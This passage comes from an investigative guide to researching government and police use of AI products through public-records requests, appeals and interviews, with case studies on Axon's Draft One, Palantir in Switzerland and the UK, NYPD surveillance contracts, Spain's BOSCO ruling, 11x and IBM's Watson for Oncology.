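EFF also seems to have missed a feature when it wrote in July that Axon's software appeared to have no way to export a list of all the officers who had used Draft One. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), dated 14 May, explains how to do almost exactly that in Axon Evidence, the company's evidence-storage product. An administrator runs an audit report for all users, downloads it as a spreadsheet and filters it for Draft One requests. The guide presents this as an update, and one manual that EFF published dated from December 2024,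 so EFF may have been working from an older version. EFF requested logs for a few officers but could have requested everyone's, at least from agencies that used Axon Evidence. It helps to check a manual's date before copying its menu steps into a request.

#### What has changed since

Since January 2026, California's *Penal Code section 13663* has required police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report, which Draft One used to discard, for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Each report must name the AI program and state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part". EFF reported in December 2025 that Utah had also passed a law requiring a disclaimer. These disclosures should help requesters as well as readers, because they give records officers a phrase to search for, as Palm Beach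 had.

Axon also changed the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 18 May, describes a setting that keeps the original draft, and attributes the setting to "new legislation". An administrator can download the saved drafts as a text file. The software doesn't save later edits, but anyone with both the draft and the final report can compare them. The setting is off by default. An agency that turns it on can also have Axon Evidence delete each draft along with the footage behind it, so the drafts may be gone before a request arrives. The guide also describes an agency-wide report of Draft One use that covers all of Axon's report-writing products.

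A request written today should therefore ask for the draft-retention setting, the agency-wide usage report, and a sample of original drafts with the matching final reports, none of which EFF could have expected to get in early 2025. The drafts may be hardest to get in California, which exempts police narrative reports from public release. But EFF has obtained other Draft One records there, including a usage log from the police in Bishop and a screenshot of the settings from Campbell.

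A separate request for the software's settings is worthwhile because agencies can change them without a new contract or policy. The Frederick police told Axon that they could isolate AI-assisted reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after they had turned it off. According to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), Tekendra Parmar used government documents to show, for Mother Jones, that police departments had switched off tools that mark reports as AI-written.

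#### Which model it uses

Axon launched Draft One, its tool for drafting police reports, in April 2024 using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, 404 Media reported at the time. This is consistent with Microsoft's account that Axon built the tool on the Azure OpenAI Service. In July 2025, EFF still described the software as using a variant of ChatGPT. The 2026 user guide doesn't name a language model. It tells agencies to allow connections to a Microsoft speech service, but that service is for dictation, so it doesn't show which model writes the drafts. An investigator who wants to tie a current police report to OpenAI should ask the agency for its security review and any notice from Axon about a change of model.

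### Why usage logs prove more than contracts

A usage log shows what people did with the software, not just what two organisations intended when they signed a contract. Software usually creates the log automatically, before anyone knows that an outsider will ask for it. Draft One's log records the officer's name, the evidence file, the type of incident, the level of the charges and whether police made an arrest. It also shows when an officer asks for a draft, is blocked because of the incident type, and then changes the type to get around the block.

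Contracts would show that a Texas sheriff's office could search Flock's camera network and had Draft One, but not how it used them in a particular case. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* describes how the office searched more than 80,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. Documents shared with 404 Media show that the office then used Draft One to help write its report on the incident.

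Chatbot histories can also show that a contract understates use, as they did in Everett, where use had spread far beyond the few paid subscriptions. The contents of the chats can matter as much as their number. For example, the Bellingham log behind the mayor's grant letter is evidence that the chatbot had an effect as well as that it was used.

However, logs omit people who use a product without signing in, as the Bellingham mayor did, and they may cover only one of a vendor's products. They can also contain private details about people who never chose to deal with the agency, so a requester may get them faster by agreeing in advance to let the agency remove names and number plates.

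### Palantir in Switzerland

Requests can also show that a company failed to make a sale. In 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik and WAV, a collective of investigative reporters, asked Swiss federal departments and offices whether they worked with Palantir, the US data-analysis company. Every one they asked said it had no business relationship with Palantir. *Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb* (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reporters then looked for evidence of contact. They asked 41 federal offices for every result of a search for "Palantir" in Acta Nova, the administration's internal records system. In total they filed 59 requests.

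This simple request names the system and the search term, so the officer has nothing to interpret. It also avoids words such as "contract" that an office could read narrowly.

The documents and follow-up questions revealed that Palantir had run a seven-year sales campaign and been immediately rejected at least nine times. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached Switzerland, the company offered the head of the Federal Chancellery free help. The health office later considered a Palantir bid to monitor its vaccination strategy but chose a competitor, partly because its press department thought Palantir was too controversial. The office that receives money-laundering reports saw a demonstration in 2022 and concluded that using the software would probably be illegal.

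In December 2024, staff gave the army chief a report of about 20 pages that called the software "impressive" but warned that the US government and its intelligence services might be able to see sensitive data. It recommended looking for alternatives. Palantir had given assurances that such a leak was technically impossible, and the defence ministry described the warning as a precautionary risk assessment. The report is good evidence of why the army held back, but it does not show that Palantir has ever passed on a customer's data.

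Nearly everything in the Swiss files supports only "offered" on the five-level scale. The files were still newsworthy because they contained officials' reasons for saying no, which might never have been written down if a purchase had gone through. Records requests could not reach Palantir's private customers in Switzerland, which according to Fichter and colleagues include the insurer Swiss Re and the drug company Novartis. A request at the cantonal level also failed. Republik (2025), in the second part of the investigation, reports that the canton of Zurich's economics department refused a request under the canton's own transparency law for any communications with Palantir.

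#### Palantir's response

Palantir used a Swiss right of reply instead of suing for defamation. The right lets anyone directly affected by a factual statement in the press demand space for a short response. Republik refused, and in January 2026 Palantir asked the Zurich Commercial Court to order replies to 23 passages, 11 in the first article and 12 in the second, according to the court's judgment, *Urteil vom 4. Juni 2026* (Handelsgericht des Kantons Zürich, 2026). Palantir told the Guardian that it wanted only to "correct material inaccuracies" (statement reproduced in Riemens, 2026).

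*La victoria de un pequeño medio suizo sobre la todopoderosa Palantir* (Otero, 2026) reports that the court rejected 22 of Palantir's 23 demands. Swissinfo's *Palantir accepts ruling in dispute with Swiss magazine Republik* (2026) reported on 29 June that the company would not appeal. According to *„Die Republik“ setzt sich gegen Palantir durch* (Kurz, 2026), the court found the magazine's account of the facts largely correct. The ruling was a clear win for Republik, but the 22 rejections do not necessarily mean that the court found all 22 passages true. The right of reply covers only statements of fact, so a court can reject a demand because the passage is an opinion.

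In the programme for a session at Dataharvest, a conference for investigative journalists, the reporters later said that three things had helped them most in court: their interview with Palantir in Zurich, the extensive opportunity they gave the company to respond before publication, and their record of every exchange. A team that plans to publish from released documents should allow time for these steps as well as for the records requests, since even a failed legal challenge took Republik almost five months to defend against.

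### How often requests succeed

In the Swiss investigation, 41 offices received the same question about the same company, which makes compliance unusually easy to measure. Four refused, and the other 37 (90%) complied at least in part. That figure is a generous measure of success, because officials had blacked out many passages in the documents and the finance department withheld the minutes of a 2018 meeting between the finance minister and a Palantir executive in California.

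Requests elsewhere are unlikely to reach 90%. The Swiss offices only had to type one word into a records system, and those that had never bought anything from Palantir had little to protect. Brauneis and Goodman asked US agencies much harder questions about how their algorithms worked. An agency that lacks such information can comply fully and still send almost nothing useful. EFF's requests fell in between, because many of the records existed but some agencies couldn't isolate them or charged too much.

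A high response rate can also hide refusals from the offices that matter most. The four Swiss offices that refused included the federal IT office and the procurement office, two of the most likely places to find a software purchase. When the reporters simply asked, the IT office confirmed that it had met Palantir three times in 2020 and 2021 and had bought nothing.

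## Contesting refusals, redactions and delay

Requesters can challenge a refusal and may get at least some of the records, because officials sometimes misread a request or claim an exemption that does not apply. Even when a challenge succeeds, the public body can take years to release the records.

### The federal route in the United States

FOIA gives a federal agency 20 working days to decide on a request. The agency can usually take ten more in "unusual circumstances", such as a very large search. Within that time it must tell the requester which records it will release and which exemptions it claims for the rest, though it may send the records later.

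A requester who gets a refusal can appeal within the agency, free of charge and without a lawyer. The agency must allow at least 90 days to file the appeal, and then has 20 working days to decide it. The requester can argue that the agency searched the wrong system or that an exemption doesn't cover a particular page. Courts normally won't hear a case from a requester who skipped the appeal.

If the agency misses its first deadline, however, the requester can go straight to court. Democracy Forward, a US legal organisation, sued the housing and state departments after they produced no records in response to its requests, some of which dated from March 2025. The requests covered the use of AI to propose repealing housing rules and to monitor international students. The Department of Veterans Affairs had released records. According to Democracy Forward, they confirm that the department was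 using AI to pick out guidance documents for repeal, and that its chief AI officer thought it had very few AI experts.

In court, the judge looks at the dispute afresh and the agency has to justify whatever it withholds. The requester is still at a disadvantage because only the agency has seen the records. Courts therefore usually require the agency to provide a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court case.

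Suppose a requester sues the invented federal park police force that bought NoteClerk. The force's index lists a three-page email, dated 12 May and withheld as internal deliberation, about whether to renew the licences. If the purchase data shows that the force renewed on 1 May, the requester can argue that the email came after the decision. A refusal letter that cited only "Exemption 5" would not have revealed the email's date.

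The agency must also release any "reasonably segregable" part of a record, meaning whatever it can separate from the exempt material. Even if the email contains exempt advice, the force may have to release the usage figures in it. When an agency withholds a whole document, a requester can ask why it could not black out just the exempt lines.

A court can order the agency to pay the legal fees of a requester who substantially wins. But the requester has to find a lawyer first, so going to court is much easier for large news organisations and legal non-profits than for a local reporter.

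### The exemptions that matter for AI

Five of FOIA's nine exemptions are especially likely to come up in requests about AI.

| Exemption | A record it might cover | What a requester can argue |
|---|---|---|
| 1: classified information | A military contract for a model | The government has officially disclosed the same facts |
| 3: other statutes | A losing company's bid | The statute does not cover this record |
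| 4: trade secrets and confidential business information | Prices, or a vendor's test results | The vendor has published the information |
| 5: internal deliberation | A memo on whether to buy a chatbot | The memo records a final decision, or contains facts that the agency can separate |
| 7(E): police techniques | The settings of a face-recognition tool | The technique is well known, or release would not help anyone evade the law |

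Classification is the hardest to contest, because judges rarely overrule an agency on national security. Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects from disclosure, can be just as hard if that statute is clear. For example, a federal procurement law bars agencies from releasing a company's competitive bid unless the contract incorporates it. Some frontier AI laws also have confidentiality rules.

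Exemption 5 is easier to challenge when the record is an email to or from a vendor, because the exemption protects discussions within and between agencies. A company trying to sell software is normally not part of those discussions.

Since 2016, an agency withholding a record has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it, unless the law prohibits release. On appeal, a requester can therefore ask what harm would come from releasing that particular record. A statement such as "release could discourage candid discussion" is too general to answer this, because it could apply to almost any memo.

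### Confidential business information after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 is the one AI vendors have the most reason to invoke. For decades, if a company had been required to submit information, courts generally let agencies withhold it under this exemption only when release was likely to cause "substantial competitive harm" or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments, and a grocery trade group fought the release. The Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court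 left open whether that assurance is always required.

The change helps vendors, because a company can show that it keeps a document private far more easily than it can prove that a rival would profit from it. But a requester can look for evidence that the information is already public. The Orange County purchase entry gives the price of 1,000 ChatGPT Enterprise seats, so nobody could plausibly call that figure confidential. A sales presentation or fact sheet might also disclose a claimed accuracy rate. If the agency warned bidders that it might publish their prices, they will struggle to show that they received an assurance of privacy.

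Exemption 4 covers only information that came from outside the government, so an agency's own evaluation of a chatbot does not qualify, although a vendor's figures quoted in it might.

The 2016 rule on foreseeable harm gives requesters another argument. It did not apply in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had made its request years earlier. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York held that the relevant harm is to the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information. This restores part of what the Supreme Court took away, at least in the states the appeals court covers.

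### The New York police contracts

State records laws have their own exemptions and disputes, and *Argus Leader* does not govern them. In New York, the longest dispute over police technology records has mostly been about how much work it would take to provide them.

Between 2007 and 2020, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) bought face-recognition software, phone trackers and other surveillance tools through "special expense" contracts, outside the normal purchasing process. Government Technology reported that the contracts totalled an estimated $3 billion. The department kept the contracts only on paper. In *Matter of Legal Aid Socy. v Records Access Officer* (2025), an appeals court, the Appellate Division, First Department, noted that nobody disputed that the programme was meant to avoid the transparency of ordinary procurement.

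In 2020 a new city law, the POST Act, required the police to publish descriptions of their surveillance technology. The city comptroller, who oversees New York's finances, ended the programme the same year. That autumn the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, asked four public bodies for the contracts and related papers.

The comptroller released thousands of pages between May 2021 and April 2022. Many lacked even the vendor's name, because the programme's rules had not allowed the comptroller to keep unredacted copies. The Department of Investigation sent 150 pages of letters about whether it had ever investigated particular vendors. The Mayor's Office had still not answered five years later.

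The NYPD refused the entire request, saying it did not "reasonably describe" the records. But the request listed the types of document that the NYPD had agreed with the comptroller in 2010 to keep, and the department stored them all in one place. The NYPD rejected an appeal in April 2021, adding that the work would also be too burdensome, and Legal Aid sued in July.

#### What the courts decided

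The NYPD cited the comptroller's partial release to argue that Legal Aid already had the contracts, so there was nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court of the State of New York, which is a trial court, rejected this argument in its *Decision + Order on Motion* (2023) because the comptroller did not have all the original unredacted documents. A requester who gets copies from a second office should therefore note what is missing from them.

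The main dispute was over the burden of releasing the files, which came to about 165,000 pages. The NYPD's only witness, a lawyer who had overseen the programme, testified that only he and one colleague were qualified to redact them and that the job would take years. In October 2023 the judge ordered the department to release documents every three months, starting by the end of March 2024. The NYPD appealed and released nothing.

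All five appeal judges upheld the order in February 2025. They found the NYPD's evidence too vague because the witness had not said how many contracts there were or roughly how many pages contained exempt information. He had not explained why the department couldn't train other staff, or hire outside reviewers and bind them to secrecy. He had barely considered the POST Act, under which the NYPD had already described many of these technologies on its website.

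The judges cited a case in which the New York State Police estimated that one person would need more than 22 years to review 440,000 pages of disciplinary files. The courts had ordered a gradual release there too. A requester whose request is called too burdensome can ask the agency similar questions, starting with how many records it has counted and how it estimated the time.

#### What the police released

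Winning the appeal did not produce any documents at first. In May 2025 Legal Aid asked the court to take up the case again, and the NYPD then agreed to a schedule. It released 470 pages on 5 August, four years and nine months after the request, and another 101 on 25 November. Those 571 pages are about a third of one percent of the total, and at that rate the NYPD would need more than 140 years to release the rest.

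The first batch of records covers four companies: Harris Corporation, ComnetiX, DataWorks Plus and MorphoTrak. Powelson reports in *Secretive NYPD surveillance tech purchases made public* that the NYPD paid Harris $610,791 for phone-tracking technology in 2009 and made another purchase for over $1.2 million in 2013. These records show that the department bought the equipment, but not how officers used it. The NYPD redacted some prices, quantities and product names. Legal Aid considers some of the redactions unjustified. The department told Powelson that the review needs specialised staff to prevent the release of sensitive information.

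The second batch includes a letter from SecureWatch24, which had a camera contract from 2019 to 2024. The company wants to protect its prices, part numbers, quantities, manufacturers' names and employees' names as trade secrets. For commercial information that isn't a trade secret, the test under New York law is still whether release would cause "substantial injury" to the company's competitive position, much like the federal test before *Argus Leader*. Releasing the quantities in an expired contract seems unlikely to do that, but the company has a better case on prices if it still charges similar ones.

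### "Neither confirm nor deny"

The NYPD admitted that it had the contracts, but a public body can also refuse to say whether it holds any information, a reply known as "neither confirm nor deny". This makes sense when a yes or no would do damage, for example if someone asks whether the police are watching a particular suspect. US agencies also use this reply, which lawyers there call a Glomar response.

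The campaign group Good Law Project asked all 45 UK police forces whether they had contracts with Palantir. *UK police forces dodge questions on Palantir* (Colbert, 2025) reports that 35 refused to answer, citing national security and law enforcement. Others did answer. Gwent Police said it knew of no past or present contract. Kent Police said that, as far as it could reasonably establish, it had not bought or tried any Palantir software, and it refused only to discuss covert operations.

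Many of the refusals followed central advice. Police Scotland later released emails in which a unit of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC, 2024) advised any force that had not formally acknowledged using Palantir to neither confirm nor deny it. Forces that had acknowledged its use could point to the published information but should still refuse to discuss covert use. According to an earlier email in the same chain, from 2022, Palantir's software was "not necessarily for covert use", but the policy covered all software except products whose use the police had acknowledged nationally, such as Microsoft's. Democracy for Sale's *Uncovered* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch has complained to the regulator about the unit's advice.

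The policy was awkward for Leicestershire Police because it had already published a notice of a Palantir contract worth more than £800,000. After Good Law Project's requests, the force removed the details from the public record. Northamptonshire Police argued that published information may later disappear, whereas a reply to a records request stays public indefinitely. An investigator should save a copy of any such notice before mentioning it to the police.

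#### The Information Commissioner's rulings

To challenge a refusal in the UK, a requester normally asks the public body to review it, then complains to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which is free. On 4 September 2025 the ICO ruled against four police forces that had refused to say whether they held information about Palantir, in *Chief Constable Surrey Police* (2025), *Chief Constable Nottinghamshire Police* (2025), *Chief Constable Hertfordshire Constabulary* (2025) and *Chief Constable Cambridgeshire Constabulary* (2025). It found that neither the national security exemption nor the law enforcement exemption applied.

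The published decisions do not name the person who complained, so these may not have been Good Law Project's own requests. The ICO ordered the forces only to say whether they held the information. Any force that held it could still refuse to release it on other grounds.

The ICO's later decision in *Chief Constable Merseyside Police* (2025) shows the limits of these victories. The force had withheld a draft privacy assessment for a proposal that it later dropped. The ICO ruled that the request did not cover the draft because it concerned the force's "use" of Palantir's services. It would have been safer to ask about proposals and trials as well. Even so, the complaint revealed the abandoned proposal.

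The ICO also accepted a "neither confirm nor deny" reply in *National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC)* (ICO, 2026), a case about Dataminr, whose AI scans public sources for signs of breaking events. It relied on the national security exemption, which it had rejected for Palantir. The Dataminr decision shows that police can still use these exemptions to hide whether they have contracts with some AI suppliers. *Leicestershire Police forced to publish Palantir contract* (Cocker, 2026), *The Canary*'s report on the Leicestershire dispute, argues that they no longer can, which may be true of Palantir.

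#### Fifteen months in Leicestershire

The requests to Leicestershire Police show how a force can move from one ground of refusal to another. On 28 January 2025, someone asked the force for Palantir contracts and privacy assessments. UK public bodies have 20 working days to reply, and ICO's *Chief Constable of Leicestershire Police* (2025) found in April that the force had missed the deadline.

In January 2026 the ICO ruled on Leicestershire Police's refusal of a request, which cited national security, law enforcement and commercial interests. ICO's *Chief Constable Leicestershire Police* (2026) ordered the force to release most of a contract but let it withhold most of the other information. The force had also refused a request for correspondence about Palantir's Nectar and Foundry systems as "vexatious", meaning abusive or unreasonably burdensome. In April, ICO (2026) rejected that ground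 and also found that the force had replied late. The force then refused the request again, citing security reasons.

The *Leicester Gazette* published the redacted contract on 22 April 2026. Much of it is standard definitions, but it names Foundry and gives the force four optional one-year extensions. The newspaper took this as confirmation that the force had deployed Foundry, although a contract alone is evidence only that the force bought it.

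#### Other ways to the answer

By August 2026, reporters knew of six police forces that had processed data with Palantir's software, at a total cost of £7.8 million since 2023. The latest, Lancashire Police, first refused to answer Good Law Project, then disclosed an £860,420 contract, according to Colbert and Chowdhury (2026), in *Palantir*. The force signed the contract on 5 March 2025, five days after Good Law Project published its count of refusals. If the force refused before that date, it had no signed contract to hide, which is a good reason never to treat "neither confirm nor deny" as confirmation.

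Reporters got around the refusals more quickly by using spending data. When they asked Cambridgeshire Police about Palantir, the force replied that it was "aware" of pilot work by its partner forces and had made no decisions of its own. Its published spending records showed a payment of £11,998 to Palantir in October 2025. When asked about the payment, the force admitted it had run its own two-month pilot. Bedfordshire Police had disclosed a £750,000 contract, but its spending records show it has paid at least £2.9 million.

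### Source code in Spain

Some requesters want the software itself. BOSCO is a program that the Spanish government uses to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a non-profit in Madrid, heard from people who believed that BOSCO had wrongly rejected them. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an analysis by the free-software campaign group FSFE, reports that one of them, a widowed pensioner, qualified whatever her income, but BOSCO rejected her after she applied on the basis of income.

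In 2018 Civio asked for BOSCO's source code. Spain's transparency council granted access to technical documents and test results but not to the code, and two courts agreed with it. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to provide the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*).

According to Civio (2025), the court found that the government had raised only a "mere risk of potential harm" to its intellectual property, without explaining the harm. In favor of disclosure, BOSCO made decisions automatically without giving reasons, and a single error could deny the discount to thousands of people. The court held that officials must weigh such interests in each case and cannot treat intellectual property or security as an automatic bar to disclosure.

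Civio concludes that the ruling applies to any algorithm that public bodies use and that affects citizens. The duty to weigh the interests does extend to commercial software, but the result could easily be different. Civio says the court considered intellectual property weaker in this case because the state owned BOSCO and was not selling it, whereas a company such as Palantir or OpenAI owns its code and makes money from it. A chatbot that helps an official draft letters is also further from the court's concerns than a program that makes the decision.

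A public body that pays for access to a commercial model usually has no copy of the code to release. Even with the code, an outsider could not work out how a language model behaves, since that depends on the model's weights. The ruling is more likely to help with records the public body does hold, such as its instructions to the model, its eligibility rules and its test results.

Spanish scholars disagree about the importance of the Bosco ruling. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, quotes one who called it a milestone and another who called it "más ruido que nueces", roughly "much ado about nothing". Quintana (2026), apparently the judge who drafted the ruling, still lists intellectual property and public security among the limits on access to source code. FSFE notes that the ruling sets a precedent only in Spain. A Dutch requester failed to get the code of an app that streams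 parliamentary debates. French courts have sometimes blocked access even though French law treats source code as a public document.

The judgment's wider reach may soon become clearer. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is preparing requests about algorithms in Spain's social security and employment services. Requesters elsewhere can also quote the judgment from the full English translation in Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025).

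### The case for secrecy

Protecting a vendor's investment is a good reason to withhold its technical designs and live bids. A vendor that spends years developing a product can lose business if a rival reads them in a public file. It may then charge governments more, or tell them less about how the product works, which would leave the public worse informed. Protecting investment is a much weaker reason to hide the total that a public body has paid, because nobody can judge whether a purchase was good value without knowing the price.

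The police chiefs' advice gives the best reasons for secrecy about police tools. If criminals learned that a tool could not search a social media site, they could move to that site. Someone who sent the same question to every force could also map where the police lacked the tool. Both reasons justify withholding details of what a tool can do. They are less convincing reasons to hide the name of a general data platform, particularly one that its supplier advertises to police forces. Palantir's UK chief told the *Telegraph* in 2025 that the company was working with almost a dozen forces.

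The advice also warned that naming software would help hackers. The Spanish government's expert went further and claimed that opening any source code creates vulnerabilities. The court replied that, by this logic, nobody could get access to any public program. It added that publication can make software safer because developers take more care and outsiders find flaws, and cited Spain's contact-tracing app Radar Covid. The court admitted that both the risk and the benefit were hypothetical. Its stronger point is that officials have to identify a specific risk in the program at issue.

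### Backlogs and delay

Delay can defeat a requester who has a good legal case, and it isn't always deliberate. In 2024 the ICO issued an enforcement notice to Surrey Police, one of the forces that later refused to answer requests about Palantir, for repeatedly failing to reply to requests. One had gone unanswered for two years. The force blamed high turnover among its information staff, the BBC reported in *Surrey Police told to act over outstanding FOIs*, but the ICO called the failure "entirely unacceptable", according to Local Government Lawyer.

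The US federal system is under far more pressure. According to Justice Department figures, it received more than a million new requests in each of the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years and ended both with a backlog of over 200,000. Requests about AI are a tiny part of this. Law Street Media's *FOIAengine*, an article by the co-creator of a commercial database of requests, counted well over 100 in the first months of 2025, including 36 from news media and 25 from non-profits. In one, a *New York Times* reporter asked the Treasury for a staff member's chats with any AI system, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Even a short request like this may take a long time, because someone has to check every chat for private or exempt material.

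AI could also add to the queue, since a chatbot can draft a detailed request in seconds and one person can then send it to fifty agencies. In a November commentary, *AI is changing both sides of FOIA*, Bisht (2026) urged agencies to prepare. It is hard to tell how much of the load already comes from chatbots, because records officers often can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a request. Anyone who drafts a request with a chatbot should check that it names real records and cut whatever the investigation doesn't need.

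It helps to note each deadline when sending a request, and to appeal or complain soon after the public body misses it. Other sources may provide the answer sooner, as Cambridgeshire's spending records did.

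## Interviewing customers, users and staff

Through interviews, investigators can learn about private customers, whose files public records laws don't cover, and fill gaps in the files of public ones. Someone who works with a product may be able to tell them in an hour whether staff use it, how it fails, and what the salesperson promised before the sale.

Interviews can reveal why a customer decided against a purchase. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, an IT director described turning down an AI product because the vendor called basic information about its performance "proprietary", a decision that procurement data would not show. Another city employee said their team had bought a chatbot service without considering the risk that it would give false answers.

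### Whom to approach first

It usually makes sense to start with people who worked with the product every day, such as an officer who drafted reports with it or the administrator who set up the accounts. The manager who signed the contract knows more about the price and the seller's promises, but has a reason to defend the purchase. Investigators can contact the seller last, because an early call may lead it to warn its customers, but it still needs enough time to respond before publication.

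Investigators can get a more balanced sample by listing customers from purchase data, published case studies and the logos on the company's website, then contacting some that renewed, some that cancelled and some that tried the product but never bought it. People who volunteer will mostly be angry, and references supplied by the company will mostly be satisfied. It also helps to count both refusals and replies, because four complaints from thirty respondents suggest a less common problem than four from five.

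### What to ask, and what to ask for

The most useful follow-up question is "How do you know?" Suppose an officer in Harlow Ferry, the invented town, says that NoteClerk makes things up. She may have witnessed the failure herself, by finding a false sentence in her own draft, or heard about it from a colleague, in which case the investigator needs to talk to the colleague. Asking her to go through one report step by step will usually show which it was.

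She may also have records. A screenshot can capture the false sentence, and an export from the software can show how often she used it. Invoices show who paid and when. The original sales presentation is better evidence of what the seller promised than a buyer's memory of it, and a cancellation email gives the customer's reasons at the time. Asking to see the same screen live on a video call is worthwhile because screenshots are easy to edit. Internal files that a source has no right to share need much more care.

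### What people get wrong

Memory is weakest on dates and quantities. If the officer remembers using NoteClerk in April, her account conflicts with the department's licence list, which shows that the administrator assigned no licences until May. She may be a month out, or she may have had a trial account that the contract doesn't mention. Her earliest email about the software might show which.

Motive is harder to deal with because people with a grudge or something to sell may still be telling the truth. Their motive often shows in what they leave out. A former salesperson who can't recall one satisfied customer deserves some caution, and so does a manager who praises a tool but can't describe using it. It can help to ask each of them for the best evidence against their own view.

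Users also may not know which company's model their chatbot uses, so two people in the same office may name different developers. Some will have asked the chatbot, but its answer is poor evidence because language models sometimes misidentify themselves. The IT office's security review is a better source.

### Confidentiality agreements

Many employees and customers have signed agreements that limit what they can say. An employee's agreement might cover almost everything learned at work, while a customer's might cover only prices or test results. Some also forbid criticism. An interviewer should ask early whether the person has signed one, and give them a chance to get legal advice before discussing anything it might cover. These agreements generally don't exempt a public body from records laws, so the investigator may be able to request a document that an employee can't talk about.

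These agreements also bias the sample toward people who never signed one or who are willing to take a risk. Offering anonymity may persuade a few more people to talk, but it makes their motives harder for readers to judge. It helps to publish as much about each source's job and dates of employment as is safe.

### The customers of 11x

11x, a start-up founded in London in 2022, sells AI agents that handle sales emails and phone calls. In March 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch reported that 11x had claimed customers it did not have and displayed the logos of companies that weren't customers, according to Tech.eu's *Founder of a16z-backed 11x steps down as CEO* (2025). Hasan Sukkar, the founder and chief executive at the time, replied that "every company we've referenced was a paying customer" that had used the product under contract for months, and that some had later left, according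 to Sifted's *Unhappy customers, overnight shifts and an office punching bag* (2025), a separate investigation published two days after TechCrunch's.

The dispute may be partly about what "customer" means. A company that paid for a few months and left could reasonably deny being a customer, even if 11x could reasonably say it had been one. 11x would still mislead buyers by displaying the company's logo after it left. For each logo, an investigator could ask the company for its contract, last invoice and cancellation date, then compare them with saved copies of the 11x website. Logos are a good place to start because the seller chose them. If one of those companies denies being a customer, the seller can't dismiss it as an unrepresentative critic.

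Sifted relied on insiders instead, and quoted no customers. Former employees said some automated emails never went out or landed in spam, and one said others reached the wrong people, which led some clients to cancel immediately. Sources said that in summer 2024 at least 70% of customers closed or paused their accounts after three months. Sukkar disputed the numbers, but the reporters had also seen internal messages from that summer in which staff put customer retention at around 20–30%. In another message, Sukkar wrote of the "urgency of the bug situation". These messages are stronger evidence than the interviews because staff wrote them at the time.

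One former employee said that 11x told them during recruitment that its customer loss rate was 5%, and that they quit after learning it was much higher. This person is a first-hand source for what 11x told recruits, but not necessarily for the true rate. Even if 5% was the monthly rate, 11x would have lost only about 14% of its customers in three months.

An employee also told TechCrunch that 11x had lost 70–80% of its customers, a claim the company rejected. This may not be independent confirmation, because both outlets used anonymous insiders and readers can't tell whether the outlets spoke to the same people. The sources gain some credibility because one former employee backed up a claim that helped the company, Sukkar's statement that annual recurring revenue had reached nearly $10 million.

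Sukkar stepped down as chief executive that May, saying that "different growth phases demand different leadership strengths".

### Watson for Oncology

An older case shows what a wider range of interviews can add. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reprints a September 2017 investigation of the product by the medical news site STAT. The reporters interviewed dozens of people, including doctors, IBM executives and AI experts, and visited Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of only two US hospitals that had adopted the product. They talked to satisfied hospitals as well as one that had dropped the project.

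| Who | What they told the reporters | How much weight it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| An oncologist at Jupiter | Watson's suggestion for a lung cancer patient was "fine", but his team had already thought of it | First-hand, about one case |
| Oncologists at a Danish hospital | Local doctors agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases | A measured result, though unpublished |
| A doctor at Manipal Hospitals, India | Watson matched the hospital's panel of specialists for the vast majority of patients | First-hand, but agreement doesn't show that patients did better |
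| The manager of a Watson programme in Thailand | Doctors at a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists followed Watson nearly 100% of the time | Probably second-hand, and his company was the hospital's majority owner |

Several people who used or bought Watson were wrong about where its advice came from. Its recommendations reflected the preferences of a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, but a senior doctor at Jupiter said he told patients it was "a worldwide consultation", and the head of a New Jersey hospital group called its information "global". The reporters could correct the mistake because they had also interviewed the doctors who trained the system and sat in on a training session.

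IBM executives told the reporters that the product was in its infancy but improving rapidly, and that it saved doctors time. The head of IBM's health division denied that relying on one hospital created any bias. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general.

#### What customers told IBM

The following year the reporters obtained parts of two internal presentations from June and July 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reported that the slides quoted a Jupiter doctor who had told IBM, "We bought it for marketing", and "We can't use it for most cases." The reporters had visited Jupiter in June 2017 and heard nothing so harsh. STAT did not name the doctor, whom the reporters may not have met on that visit. But a hospital that advertises its use of a product has an obvious reason to criticize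 it less in public than in private. An interviewer can get closer to the private view by asking what the customer has complained about to the supplier, and whether any emails or support tickets record it.

Andrew Norden, the IBM executive who gave the presentations, also sounded different in public. In the 2017 article he dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson, pointing out that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes. In his June slides he had warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best". He could have held both views, but he gave no hint of the second in the interview. By 2018 he had left IBM, and he told the reporters that he was therefore "unable to discuss IBM or its business". The wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

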